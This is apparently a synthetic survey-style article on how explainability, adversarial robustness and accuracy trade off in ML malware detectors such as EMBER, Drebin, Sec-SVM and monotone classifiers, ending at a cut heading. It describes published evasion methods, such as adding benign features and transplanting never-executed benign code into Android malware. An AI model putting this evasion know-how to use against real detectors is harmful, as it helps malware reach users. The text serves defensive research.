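# Trade-offs between explainability, adversarial robustness and accuracy in deployed security classifiers

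## What security classifiers do, and what explainability, robustness and accuracy mean for them

A security classifier, also called a detector, is a program that sorts inputs into two classes, malicious and benign. Antivirus products use classifiers to check files, mail gateways use them to check incoming messages, and intrusion detection systems use them to check network traffic. Many detectors now use machine learning to infer the difference between the classes from examples, whereas older ones matched inputs against signatures of known threats.

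Detectors have to work against people who try to evade them. Someone who writes ransomware earns nothing if antivirus software stops it, and so has a reason to alter the program until it gets through. Whoever runs a detector therefore cares about adversarial robustness and explainability as well as accuracy. Accuracy is how often the detector is right about ordinary inputs. Adversarial robustness is how well it keeps its performance when someone changes inputs to fool it, within a stated limit on the changes. Explainability is a looser term that covers several ways for a person to find out why the detector made a decision. Improving one of these properties can worsen another, and how large the trade-off appears depends a good deal on how one measures each property.

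### From a file to an alert

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) describes a Windows malware detector whose every stage is public. Anderson and Roth worked at Endgame, a security company, but the detector was a research baseline with default settings, not a product. The paper includes an abridged record of one file, which is enough to follow that file through the main steps.

The file first appeared in January 2017 and is 33,334 bytes long. It imports 41 functions from Windows libraries, including one that reads how long the computer has been running. It has no digital signature, and its 170 printable strings include no web address or registry key. A parser collects these properties, called features, without running the file, and at this stage a person can still read them.

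The model takes only numbers as input, so a second step converts the record into a list of 2,351 numbers. File size enters the list unchanged. A hash function assigns the name of each imported function to one of 1,024 slots, and the model receives only the slots. Two unrelated functions can share a slot, so an explanation that identifies a slot does not always identify a single function.

The list then goes to 100 small decision trees. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to single numbers in the list until the file reaches one of at most 31 end points. That end point slightly raises or lowers a running total, which is finally rescaled to a score between 0 and 1. With the threshold at 0.871, the detector caught about 93% of the malicious test files and flagged fewer than 0.1% of the benign ones. A lower threshold raised the detection rate to 98.2%, with a false positive rate below 1%.

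Anderson and Roth gave no score for the example file, but if it were 0.90, the detector would raise an alert. An analyst would then have to decide whether to quarantine the file, investigate the machine or dismiss the alert, and the score alone would give little basis for that decision.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a detector classifies correctly. Because malware is rare, it is a poor measure of how useful a detector is to an analyst. If a company scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign files. If it catches 98.2% of the malware, it also raises 982 true alarms, so about one alarm in eleven is real. Its clean accuracy is 99.0%, which is lower than the 99.9% of a program that labels every file benign and detects no malware.

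The stricter EMBER threshold, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, makes the analyst's work much easier. It produces 999 false alarms and roughly 930 true ones, so nearly half of the alerts are worth investigating. Its accuracy of 99.89% is still slightly below that of a program that flags nothing.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, list this neglect of rarity, which they call the base-rate fallacy, among ten common errors in the field. They also show how accuracy can hide a failure. They trained a classifier on the features of Drebin, an Android malware detector, using benign apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app markets. When the malware also came from Google Play, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the share of malware caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. The classifier had partly learned to distinguish app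 stores, and the address play.google.com was among its five strongest signs of a benign app.

A more useful measure is the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of malicious inputs caught when a set share of benign inputs, such as 1%, is wrongly flagged. This measure still depends on the test files. For example, the first edition of the EMBER dataset covers 1.1 million files, with 900,000 for training, a third of them unlabelled, and 200,000 for testing. Anderson and Roth counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors flagged it, and as benign only if none did. They called the dataset relatively "easy" because it leaves out every doubtful file.

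EMBER holds the readable features, label and fingerprint of each original file, but not the programs themselves, because copyright law often forbids sharing benign software. This was enough for it to become a common benchmark. *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (2021) describes a second edition of 1 million files scanned in or before 2018, with 600,000 labelled files for training. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still used a classifier trained on that edition. Because the editions differ in files and features, a result on one does not carry over directly to another.

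The current successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), is far larger, with 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android apps and PDFs. Its baseline model catches 94.48% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. The dataset also includes a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal missed at first. The area under the baseline's precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.997 on ordinary test files but 0.572 on the missed files. Part of that drop occurred because malware was rarer in the second test, which mixed a few thousand malicious files with 303,000 benign ones, while the first had equal numbers. But rarity doesn't explain all of it, because the model scored 0.899 in a third test that mixed the same benign files with 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data. Evasive malware is harder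 for this kind of model to detect, even when nobody has designed it to evade the model itself.

### What attackers do, and what they know

In an evasion attack, an attacker changes a malicious input so that an already trained detector classifies it as benign. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data to change what the detector learns. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a pattern that makes the detector misclassify any input containing it but leaves its behaviour on other inputs mostly unchanged.

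A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which change would lower the score fastest. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues, 2020) separates attacks that use the confidence score from attacks that use only the verdict. A score shows whether each small change helped, and from enough nearby scores an attacker can estimate the change that a white-box attacker would calculate. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model to imitate the detector, attack the substitute, and hope that the same changes work on the original.

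Arp and colleagues recommend testing with white-box attacks where possible, based on Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They also want testers to assume an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and targets it. More than half of the 30 prominent security papers they reviewed fell at least partly short in how they modelled the attacker.

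A robustness figure also needs to state how much the attacker may change the malware. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the malware with a calculator program and count that as evasion. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) limited the number of features an attacker may add to an app and plotted the detection rate, at a 1% false positive rate, against that number. One detector can look better than another at five added features and worse at fifty, so the whole curve is more informative than a single point.

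### Changed malware must still run

Much research on adversarial attacks began with images, where an attacker can change the colour of any pixel and still have a valid picture. Software is harder to alter without breaking it. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of replacing a call that writes a file with one that reads it, which changes what the program does. Changing an arbitrary byte may make the program crash.

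Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put this difference into formal terms. The problem space holds the real objects, here files. The feature space holds the lists of numbers that the model sees. A feature mapping $\varphi$ leads from a file $z$ to its numbers $\varphi(z)$. Write $f$ for the score and $t$ for the threshold. Slightly simplified, an attack in feature space looks for a permitted change $\delta$ to the numbers such that

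$$f(\varphi(z)+\delta) < t.$$

An attack in problem space looks for a transformation $T$ of the file itself such that

$$f(\varphi(T(z))) < t,$$

and the new file $T(z)$ has to meet four conditions. The attacker must be able to carry out the transformation. The file must keep its behaviour, which Pierazzi and colleagues check with a set of tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. And it must survive routine preprocessing, such as a step that strips out code the program never executes.

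The white-box attacker's calculation works in feature space and yields a list of numbers, which is hard to turn back into a file. The mapping from software to features usually has no inverse. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, adds that the mapping is usually not differentiable, so the attacker can't follow a gradient through it. Features also don't change one at a time. Adding text to a file raises the string count, but it also shifts the byte frequencies and the entropy. These unintended changes, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, can push the score in the wrong direction for the attacker.

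A robustness test in feature space can therefore understate a detector's robustness by counting evasions that no working file could produce. It can also overstate robustness by limiting the attacker to, say, twenty changed features, when a real attacker can change hundreds at once by transplanting a large block of harmless code.

### Three things that go by the name of explainability

Some models are interpretable by design. A linear model is a list of weights, one per feature, and a short decision tree fits on a page. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that the best explanation of such a model is the model itself. But Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can follow a linear model in which thousands of features contribute to a decision. EMBER's baseline, with 100 trees of up to 31 end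 points each, is also too large for a reader to follow, even though each test in it is simple.

For models like that one, people use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method examines the trained model and produces an account of a decision. The account is often a set of attributions, which are numbers for how much each feature contributed. The account can be wrong, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the model computes. A later section covers how people manipulate methods such as SHAP to produce misleading accounts.

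Explanations also raise the question of disclosure, or who gets to see them. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, distinguishes a detector's users, its designers and adversaries. It found that some research gives explanations to users and designers in a way that also exposes those explanations to adversaries. (The survey also calls readable models "white-box", which in this sense does not refer to what an attacker knows.) There is little evidence on whether explanations help analysts, as the survey found user studies in only 14% of cases.

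Requiring a detector to be readable changes the detector itself, and so may change how hard it is to evade. If the resulting model relies on a handful of features, an attacker has to deal with only those; a readable model that spreads its weight across many features doesn't have this weakness. An attribution kept inside the company doesn't change the detector's decisions, and it affects security only through what people do after reading it. Disclosure doesn't change the decisions either, but it gives a black-box attacker some of the information a white-box attacker has.

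Arguments about explainability and security often mix these meanings. Rosenberg and colleagues, at the security company Deep Instinct, concluded that advocates of more interpretable classifiers should account for greater vulnerability to attack. But in their attack, the adversary computes attributions on a substitute model and transfers the result to the target. The attack requires neither an interpretable target nor a disclosed explanation, so keeping the target opaque would not have prevented it.

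### How attribution methods work

The simplest attribution is the gradient. For each feature $x_i$, it gives the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes when only that feature changes slightly. In a linear model, the slope is the feature's weight, so every file gets the same explanation. Features that a file lacks can also get large values, which makes the explanation hard to read. Gradient\*Input avoids this by multiplying each slope by the feature's value, so absent features, whose value is zero, get an attribution of zero.

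Both methods look at the slope in one spot, and the spot can be uninformative. Imagine a score that rises by 1 for each of two suspicious features but can never exceed 1. For a file with both features the score sits on a plateau, all slopes are zero, and both methods attribute nothing to either feature. Integrated Gradients gets around this by starting from a neutral baseline $x'$, often all zeros, and averaging the slopes along the straight line to the file:

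$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the score rises over the first half of the line and stays flat over the second, so each feature's attribution is 0.5. The attributions add up to the difference between the file's score and the baseline's, which is 1 here. Melis and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients and Gradient\*Input give identical results for a linear model with a baseline of zeros.

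Decision trees have no useful slopes, since their score moves in jumps. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs only the model's outputs. It makes many variants of the input by switching off random sets of its components, scores each variant with the model, and gives more weight to variants closer to the original. It then fits a small linear model to these scores, using a limited number of components, and presents that linear model's weights as the explanation. The explanation holds near that input and may not describe the model elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the score bends sharply even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

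SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start from the average score, when nothing about the file is known. Reveal its features one at a time and record how much each moves the score. Because the amount depends on the order, average it over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $F$ is the set of all features, the attribution of feature $i$ is

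$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

In an example with two features, A and B, the score is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

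A receives 0.5 and B receives 0.3, which add up to the full rise of 0.8. Of that rise, 0.2 occurs only when both features are present, and SHAP splits it evenly between them. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution meets all three of these conditions: the attributions sum to the score, missing features receive zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when its contribution grows.

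A feature's SHAP attribution doesn't predict how much the score would change if that feature were removed, though. If an attacker could strip A from this file and leave B in place, the score would fall by 0.6, to 0.3, even though A's attribution is 0.5. SHAP ranks the features in a sensible order for someone deciding which to change first, but the size of the effect has to be measured by making the change.

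A detector like EMBER's has 2,351 features, too many to go through every subset, so practical versions of SHAP take shortcuts. For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee compute the values directly from the weights, assuming the features are independent. For tree models such as EMBER's baseline, the later Tree SHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values. Kernel SHAP works on any model. It scores a sample of feature combinations and fits the same kind of regression as LIME, with weights chosen to recover Shapley values. It commonly treats features as independent, but software features are far from independent, so its explanation may rest partly on combinations of values that no real file has.

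These measures let us state the trade-offs as three questions. How much malware gets through, at the same false-positive rate, when a security team requires a model it can read? How much accuracy does a detector lose on unaltered files after its makers harden it against files altered to evade it? Does a detector become easier to evade when its structure is readable, when attackers can compute attributions for it or for a substitute model, or when its owner shows the explanations to outsiders?

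## Android malware: Drebin and its hardened version, Sec-SVM

Drebin is a research detector for Android malware that is light enough to run on a phone. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues introduced it in *Drebin* (2014). It adds up one weight for each feature it finds in an app and lists the features with the largest weights as the reasons for an alert. Anyone with the model, including an attacker, can read those weights, so researchers have often used Drebin to study whether readable detectors are easier to evade. One result of that work is Sec-SVM, a variant that limits the size of each weight.

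### A score that is a sum of weights

An Android app is an archive of compiled code and a manifest, which declares what the app needs. Drebin reads both without running the app and collects eight kinds of strings. Four come from the manifest: the hardware the app requests, the permissions it requests, the names of its components (such as screens and background services), and the system events it responds to. The other four come from the code: calls to functions that Android protects with permissions, the permissions those calls use, calls that often occur in malware, and network addresses.

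Each string is a feature, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if it doesn't. The apps in the original experiments contained about 545,000 different features, though any one app has only a small fraction of them. A linear support vector machine (SVM) learns a weight $w_s$ for each feature $s$ by looking for the boundary that separates malicious from benign training apps with the widest margin. The score of an app $x$ is the sum of the weights of the features it contains,

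$$f(x)=\sum_{s\in x} w_s,$$

and Drebin flags the app if the score exceeds a threshold. Features typical of malware have positive weights, and features typical of benign apps have negative ones.

Drebin takes its explanation directly from this sum. It selects the app's features with the largest weights towards the malicious class and inserts their names into sentence templates, producing sentences such as "App uses hardware feature camera." Drebin uses no separate attribution method that could misrepresent the model, but the explanation is still selective because it leaves out every feature that counted in the app's favour.

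FakeInstaller, the most common malware family in the data, hides in repackaged copies of popular apps and sends text messages to premium-rate numbers owned by its makers. The five features with the highest average weights across the family were a call that sends texts (1.12), the permission to send texts (0.84), telephony hardware (0.57), another call that sends texts (0.52) and the permission to read the phone's state (0.50). These features fit what the malware does, and they overlap considerably, since an app that sends texts will have most of them.

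Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues checked the explanations against the known behaviour of four malware families. This makes the explanations plausible, but it doesn't show whether they would help phone users make better decisions. Most of the benign apps that Drebin flagged also used text messages and sensitive data, so people with these apps would see much the same explanations as people with infected phones.

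Drebin caught 94% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate when trained and tested on random splits of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps from August 2010 to October 2012. It caught more malware than nine of the ten antivirus scanners run on the same files, but the comparison somewhat favors Drebin because the scanners had lower false-positive rates, between 0% and 0.3%.

### Why a few added features are enough

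In a linear detector, a benign feature lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the app contains. Suppose a malicious app scores 3.2 above the threshold, and the two strongest benign features it lacks have weights of −2.5 and −1.5. Adding both puts the app 0.8 below the threshold. If no benign feature had a weight below −0.5, the attacker would need to add at least seven.

An attacker can usually add features without breaking the malware. An extra permission in the manifest doesn't change what the app already does, whereas removing one that the malware needs would stop it from working. The features that the classifier treats as benign may also have little to do with whether an app is benign. In the retraining experiment by Arp, Quiring and colleagues described earlier, the address of Google's app store was among the strongest benign signs, and anyone can put an address in an app.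 Drebin's designers warned in 2014 that attackers could lower the score by adding benign features, and they expected frequent retraining to limit the damage.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) measured how serious the problem was in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, whose co-authors included two of Drebin's designers. They trained the detector on 30,000 apps, kept the 10,000 most informative features, and simulated a white-box attacker who changes the usable features with the heaviest weights first. Changing two features lowered the detection rate to 60% at a 1% false-positive rate. The detector's heaviest weight was about 2.5 in absolute value. The features changed most often included a declaration that the app uses a touchscreen, which appeared in 0.6% of the malware.

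### Sec-SVM puts a limit on every weight

Demontis and colleagues started from a bound on how much an attacker gains per change. Let $x'$ be the altered app, $K$ the number of changed features, and $|w_{(1)}|\ge|w_{(2)}|\ge\dots$ the absolute weights in descending order. The average fall in the score per change then satisfies

$$\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{K}\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}|\;\le\;\max_j|w_j| .$$

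Capping the largest weight therefore limits the effect of any single change. If the absolute weights sum to 1, the right-hand side is smallest when they are all equal and reaches 1 when a single feature has all the weight.

Sec-SVM builds the cap into training. With $y_i=+1$ for a malicious training app and $y_i=-1$ for a benign one, it solves

$$\min_{w,b}\;\tfrac12\,w^\top w + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\bigr)
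\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_k^{\mathrm{lb}}\le w_k\le w_k^{\mathrm{ub}}\ \text{for every } k .$$

The sum penalises training apps that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the term before it keeps the weights small. The constant $C$ sets the balance between the two, and $b$ is a learned constant added to the score. An ordinary SVM minimises the same expression. Sec-SVM adds only the lower and upper bounds on each weight, which force the model to rely on many features where a few heavily weighted ones would otherwise have been enough.

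The bounds themselves came from a search that rewarded the detection rate on unaltered apps and, with a hundredth of the emphasis, the detection rate under simulated attack. The search gave malicious features a higher ceiling than benign ones. This makes sense against an attacker who finds it easier to add features than to remove them. (A bound of zero on the benign side would mean that no added feature could lower the score at all, which is the idea behind the monotone detectors of the next section.)

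The largest weight in Sec-SVM was 0.5 on average, a fifth of Drebin's. The cap on weights also shrinks the malicious weights that give malware its high starting score, so the benefit has to be measured rather than inferred from that ratio. Under the same white-box attack, it took fifteen changed features to lower Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60%, compared with two for Drebin. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, but these figures give a ratio of 7.5.

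They also simulated an attacker who doesn't know the learning algorithm and only makes malware statistically resemble benign apps. Each change was less effective, but after many changes the malware's features almost matched those of benign apps. At that point, no learning algorithm can tell the two apart using these features, however it distributes its weights.

### What the limit costs in detection

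Demontis and colleagues say only that Sec-SVM's detection is slightly worse when there is no attack. They also tested an older way of spreading the weights, which averages 50 SVMs trained on random subsets of the apps and features. This detector had more even weights than Drebin and the highest detection rate on unaltered apps, above 96% at a 1% false-positive rate, but it was less robust than Sec-SVM. So some spreading did not reduce accuracy here, and may even have improved it, while the stronger limits in Sec-SVM reduced it slightly.

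The loss in detection looks much larger in the experiments of Pierazzi and colleagues, who trained both detectors on newer apps, from 2017 and 2018. They chose Sec-SVM's cap so that it lost at most 2% of the area under the ROC curve, a summary of detection over all thresholds. Before any attack, Drebin caught 5,330 of 5,952 malicious test apps (89.5%), while Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69.0%), a drop of about 20 percentage points despite the 2% limit. These counts use each detector's own decision boundary rather than a shared false-positive rate, so part of the gap may reflect fewer false alarms from Sec-SVM. Anyone deciding whether to deploy Sec-SVM would need to know its detection rate at the false-positive rate they intend to use.

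### Measuring how evenly a detector spreads its reasons

Simulating attacks on a detector can be slow, especially for nonlinear models, where it may take hundreds of thousands of steps. Attributions are faster to compute, since a simple gradient method needs only one gradient per app. Melis and colleagues, whose team included some of Sec-SVM's creators, therefore asked whether attributions alone could indicate how robust a detector is. They guessed that a detector whose attributions are spread over many features would be harder to evade with a few changes.

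For this spread, which they call explanation evenness, they borrowed two measures from earlier work. Take the attributions for one app, drop their signs, sort them from largest to smallest as $|r_{(1)}|\ge\dots\ge|r_{(m)}|$, and let $F(r,k)$ be the share of the total held by the top $k$:

$$F(r,k)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|r_{(i)}|}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}|r_{(j)}|},\qquad
\mathcal E_1(r)=\frac{2}{m-1}\Bigl[m-\sum_{k=1}^{m}F(r,k)\Bigr],\qquad
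\mathcal E_2(r)=\frac1m\,\frac{\sum_j|r_{(j)}|}{|r_{(1)}|}.$$

$\mathcal E_1$ depends on the whole distribution of attributions, whereas $\mathcal E_2$ is the average attribution divided by the largest. An example with four attributions that sum to 1 is enough to show how both measures behave.

| Attributions | $\mathcal E_1$ | $\mathcal E_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.625 |
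| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two middle rows have the same largest value, so $\mathcal E_2$ doesn't distinguish them, although the attributions in one are clearly more concentrated.

Melis and colleagues computed both measures for five classifiers trained on Drebin's features. Four were linear: Drebin's own SVM, Sec-SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression. The fifth was an SVM with an RBF kernel, which scores an app by its similarity to training apps, so its boundary is curved and can't be described by a list of weights. The data came from the Drebin collection and from Tesseract, a newer set of 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. Most of the Tesseract malware was flagged by only four to ten antivirus scanners, compared with 30 to 35 for most of the Drebin malware.

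The attacker was white-box and could only add features. On both datasets, Sec-SVM had a slightly lower detection rate than the other classifiers before the attack, and the attacker had to add more than 20 features on average to fool it.

### A harder detector with a less informative list of reasons

One FakeInstaller sample from the study shows how evenness affects an explanation. Both the RBF-kernel SVM and Sec-SVM recognised it as malware. The table lists the ten largest Gradient\*Input attributions as percentages of the total absolute attribution. A minus sign marks a feature that counted as evidence the app was benign.

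| RBF-kernel SVM | % | Sec-SVM | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to send texts | 10.35 | Permission to read phone state | 3.51 |
| Call that reads the network operator | 10.05 | Call that reads the network operator | 3.51 |
| Launcher event | −8.89 | Permission to send texts | 3.51 |
| Call that releases a wake lock | −8.01 | Component "C2DMBroadcastReceiver" | 3.51 |
| Permission to read phone state | 5.03 | Internet permission | 3.44 |
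| Permission to receive texts | −5.00 | Component "ShowLink" | 3.39 |
| Component "C2DMBroadcastReceiver" | 4.56 | Component "Main" | 3.39 |
| Permission to read texts | 3.52 | Component "Notificator" | 3.39 |
| Data message received | 3.50 | Component "Checker" | 3.39 |
| Call that shows a notification | −3.49 | Component "OffertActivity" | 3.39 |
| Total, signs ignored | 62.40 | Total, signs ignored | 34.43 |

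Sec-SVM was more even than the RBF-kernel SVM, with an $\mathcal E_1$ of 73% against 46% and an $\mathcal E_2$ of 66% against 22%. It was also harder to evade. An attacker had to add 31 features to this app before Sec-SVM missed it, but markedly fewer before the RBF-kernel SVM did.

But a list of ten features accounts for 62% of the total attribution in the RBF-kernel SVM and only 34% in Sec-SVM. The published figures imply that the app had about 43 features with non-zero attributions, so a detector that spread attribution evenly would put 23% into any ten of them. Sec-SVM isn't far from that, and its list would need at least 19 features to cover 62%. Four of the RBF-kernel SVM's ten features count as evidence that the app is benign, so a Drebin-style list of suspicious features would leave them out. The remaining six carry 37% of the attribution, compared with 21% for Sec-SVM's top six.

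The order of Sec-SVM's list is also little help in deciding which reason to investigate first, because the top one outweighs the tenth by about 0.1 percentage points. Six of the ten entries are names of the app's own components. These names may help an analyst recognise this malware family, but they give little idea of what the app does. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues had warned that renaming components could make such features useless, and a test in which the attacker only adds features wouldn't reveal that weakness.

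This conflict between evenness and short explanations follows from the definitions. $F(r,10)$ is exactly the share of the total that a ten-line explanation covers, and $\mathcal E_1$ rises as the values of $F$ fall. The other measure gives a direct limit, since the top $k$ attributions can never hold more than

$$F(r,k)\;\le\;\frac{k}{m\,\mathcal E_2(r)} .$$

For Sec-SVM and this app, the limit is 35% with $k=10$. Demontis and colleagues had described the same conflict as a trade-off between security and the sparsity of the model's weights. A model with few weights is easy to describe, but an attacker can evade it by changing a few features.

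The problem is worse for apps with more features. The study's other example, from the Plankton family, had about 200 features with non-zero attributions, and Sec-SVM's ten largest could make up at most 9.3% of the total. Grouping features by theme, such as all those related to text messages, might help an analyst more, because many small attributions can add up to one understandable reason.

Sec-SVM is still interpretable by design. It is a weighted sum, so a reader with the full list of weights can reproduce every decision, which is impossible with a list of weights for the RBF-kernel SVM. Sec-SVM was also harder to evade than the RBF-kernel SVM in this comparison. However, its decisions can no longer be summarised in the few lines that Drebin was designed to show on a phone screen.

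### How far evenness predicts robustness

Two examples could be a coincidence, so Melis and colleagues correlated evenness with robustness over a sample of malware. They scored each app's robustness by how well the classifier still detected it as the number of added features grew. The table shows Pearson correlations between robustness and $\mathcal E_1$, computed from Integrated Gradients.

| Classifier | Drebin data | Tesseract data |
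|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Linear SVM (Drebin) | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| RBF-kernel SVM | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |

These correlations are all positive, but for the linear classifiers they are weaker on the newer data. For ridge regression on Tesseract, a correlation of 0.18 means evenness accounts for about 3% of the variation in robustness, and with $\mathcal E_2$ the correlation is only 0.10. The study's text reports p-values below 0.01 throughout for Tesseract, but its table gives higher values for ridge regression.

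The choice of attribution method matters even more. The plain gradient gives every app the same explanation in a linear model, so no correlation with robustness can be computed. For the RBF-kernel SVM, it gave a correlation between $\mathcal E_1$ and robustness of 0.04 on the Drebin data and −0.78 on Tesseract. An engineer who relied on it for Tesseract would have mistaken the apps that were easiest to disguise for the hardest.

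These correlations run across apps within a single classifier, so they indicate which malware is hard to disguise from that classifier. A security team choosing between detectors needs a comparison across classifiers. Melis and colleagues also compared average evenness with the average detection rate for 1 to 50 added features across classifiers, and found mostly significant correlations using Gradient\*Input and Integrated Gradients. But that comparison is weak evidence about other learning algorithms, because it covers only five and one of them is Sec-SVM, which its makers designed to be both even and robust.

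For linear classifiers, differences in apps' starting scores may also explain the correlations within a classifier. An attacker who can only add features uses ones that the app lacks, and Gradient\*Input gives every absent feature an attribution of zero, so the explanation of an unaltered app shows none of the weights the attacker will exploit. Those weights are the same for every app, so some apps are harder to disguise than others mainly because they start with higher scores. Apps with many moderately suspicious features might well have both a high score and even attributions. The published correlations don't adjust for the starting score, so it's unclear how much evenness itself contributes.

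Melis and colleagues limit their claim to attacks that change few features in a binary feature space like Drebin's. Within those limits, evenness is a reasonable way to pick candidates for a proper attack test, but it can't replace the test.

### Attacks with apps that run

Demontis and colleagues assumed that an attacker who has to change many features will probably break the malware or leave visible traces, so Sec-SVM should stop many attacks by raising the number of changes needed. This was plausible at the time. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an earlier tool for altering Android malware whose output tended to stop working after about ten modifications, too few to evade Sec-SVM.

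Pierazzi and colleagues then built a more reliable attack, which takes pieces of code from benign apps, along with whatever those pieces need to be valid, and transplants them into malware. The transplanted code sits behind conditions that are always false, so it never runs and the malware behaves as before. Drebin and Sec-SVM still count its features because they analyze code without running it. The attacker knows the detector completely, but may add at most one permission with each transplanted piece and none that Android classifies as dangerous.

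Pierazzi and colleagues tried this on all the malware that each detector had caught. Every altered app that the tool managed to build evaded its detector, whether Drebin or Sec-SVM. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the underlying software failed, which they attribute to bugs in a research prototype. They installed and started the altered apps on an emulator to check that the apps still worked. This is a basic test, and the claim that the malicious behaviour survives depends mainly on the added code never running.

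Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, more than 50 on average, but each transplanted piece of code brings many at once. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. On general app statistics, the great majority of the altered apps stayed within the range of benign apps, and those built to evade Sec-SVM differed little from those built to evade Drebin.

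In that experiment, Sec-SVM missed 1,222 more unaltered malicious apps than Drebin at the detectors' own boundaries. In return, an attacker with this tool and full knowledge of the detector had to let the tool add more code. The extra changes could still be an obstacle for someone who edits malware by hand or has a less reliable tool, so Sec-SVM's value depends on which attackers a defender expects. A defender could also run suspicious apps and ignore code that never executes, but that would require a different kind of detector from one that only reads files.

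Researchers continue to attack detectors of this type. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) presents an attack on classifiers trained on Drebin's features, which it describes as a widely used benchmark, and *DroidBreaker* (2026) covers further attacks that produce functioning apps. Deployed detectors also face malware that changes for other reasons. Pierazzi and colleagues deliberately excluded the effect of such changes from their experiment by randomly mixing apps from different dates. *McNdroid* (2026), which presents a benchmark covering twelve years of Android malware, reports that long-term changes in malware make detectors less robust and alter their explanations. The explanations that analysts have learned to trust can therefore go out of date along with the detector, even if nobody attacks it.

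## Monotone malware detectors at Microsoft and in research

Sec-SVM's weight bounds make each added feature less useful to an attacker, who can respond by adding more features. A monotone detector makes such additions useless, because its malice score can never fall when chosen features increase. Researchers proposed several such malware detectors in 2018, and Microsoft put some into its antivirus product later that year. Their main drawback is that they can use very little evidence that a file is harmless, so they tend to catch less malware at the same false-positive rate.

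### Why added content can't lower the score

Write $x\le x'$ if every feature in $x'$ is at least as large as the same feature in $x$. A detector $f$ is monotone if

$$x\le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)\le f(x').$$

Suppose the detector flags a malicious file $z$, so its score is at least the threshold $t$. The attacker then makes a new file $T(z)$ by adding content. If additions never lower a feature, then

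$$\varphi(z)\le\varphi(T(z)),\quad\text{and so}\quad t\le f(\varphi(z))\le f(\varphi(T(z))).$$

The detector still flags the new file, however much the attacker adds and however well they know the model.

This guarantee covers only malware that the detector already catches. An attacker can still remove a suspicious feature, rewrite the code, or pack the program, compressing or encrypting it so that its real contents appear only when it runs. If the designers constrained only some features, the attacker can change the others freely.

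The guarantee also fails if adding content lowers a feature's value. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give the example of EMBER's byte histograms. Adding text lowers some of the byte frequencies, so an attacker who only adds content can still evade a monotone classifier trained on them.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse. If a detector resists a given set of file changes, one can rewrite it as a transformation of its features followed by a monotone detector. The transformation can be the original detector's score, so the theorem doesn't help a designer choose features that would make a monotone detector accurate.

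### Choosing features that attackers can't easily remove

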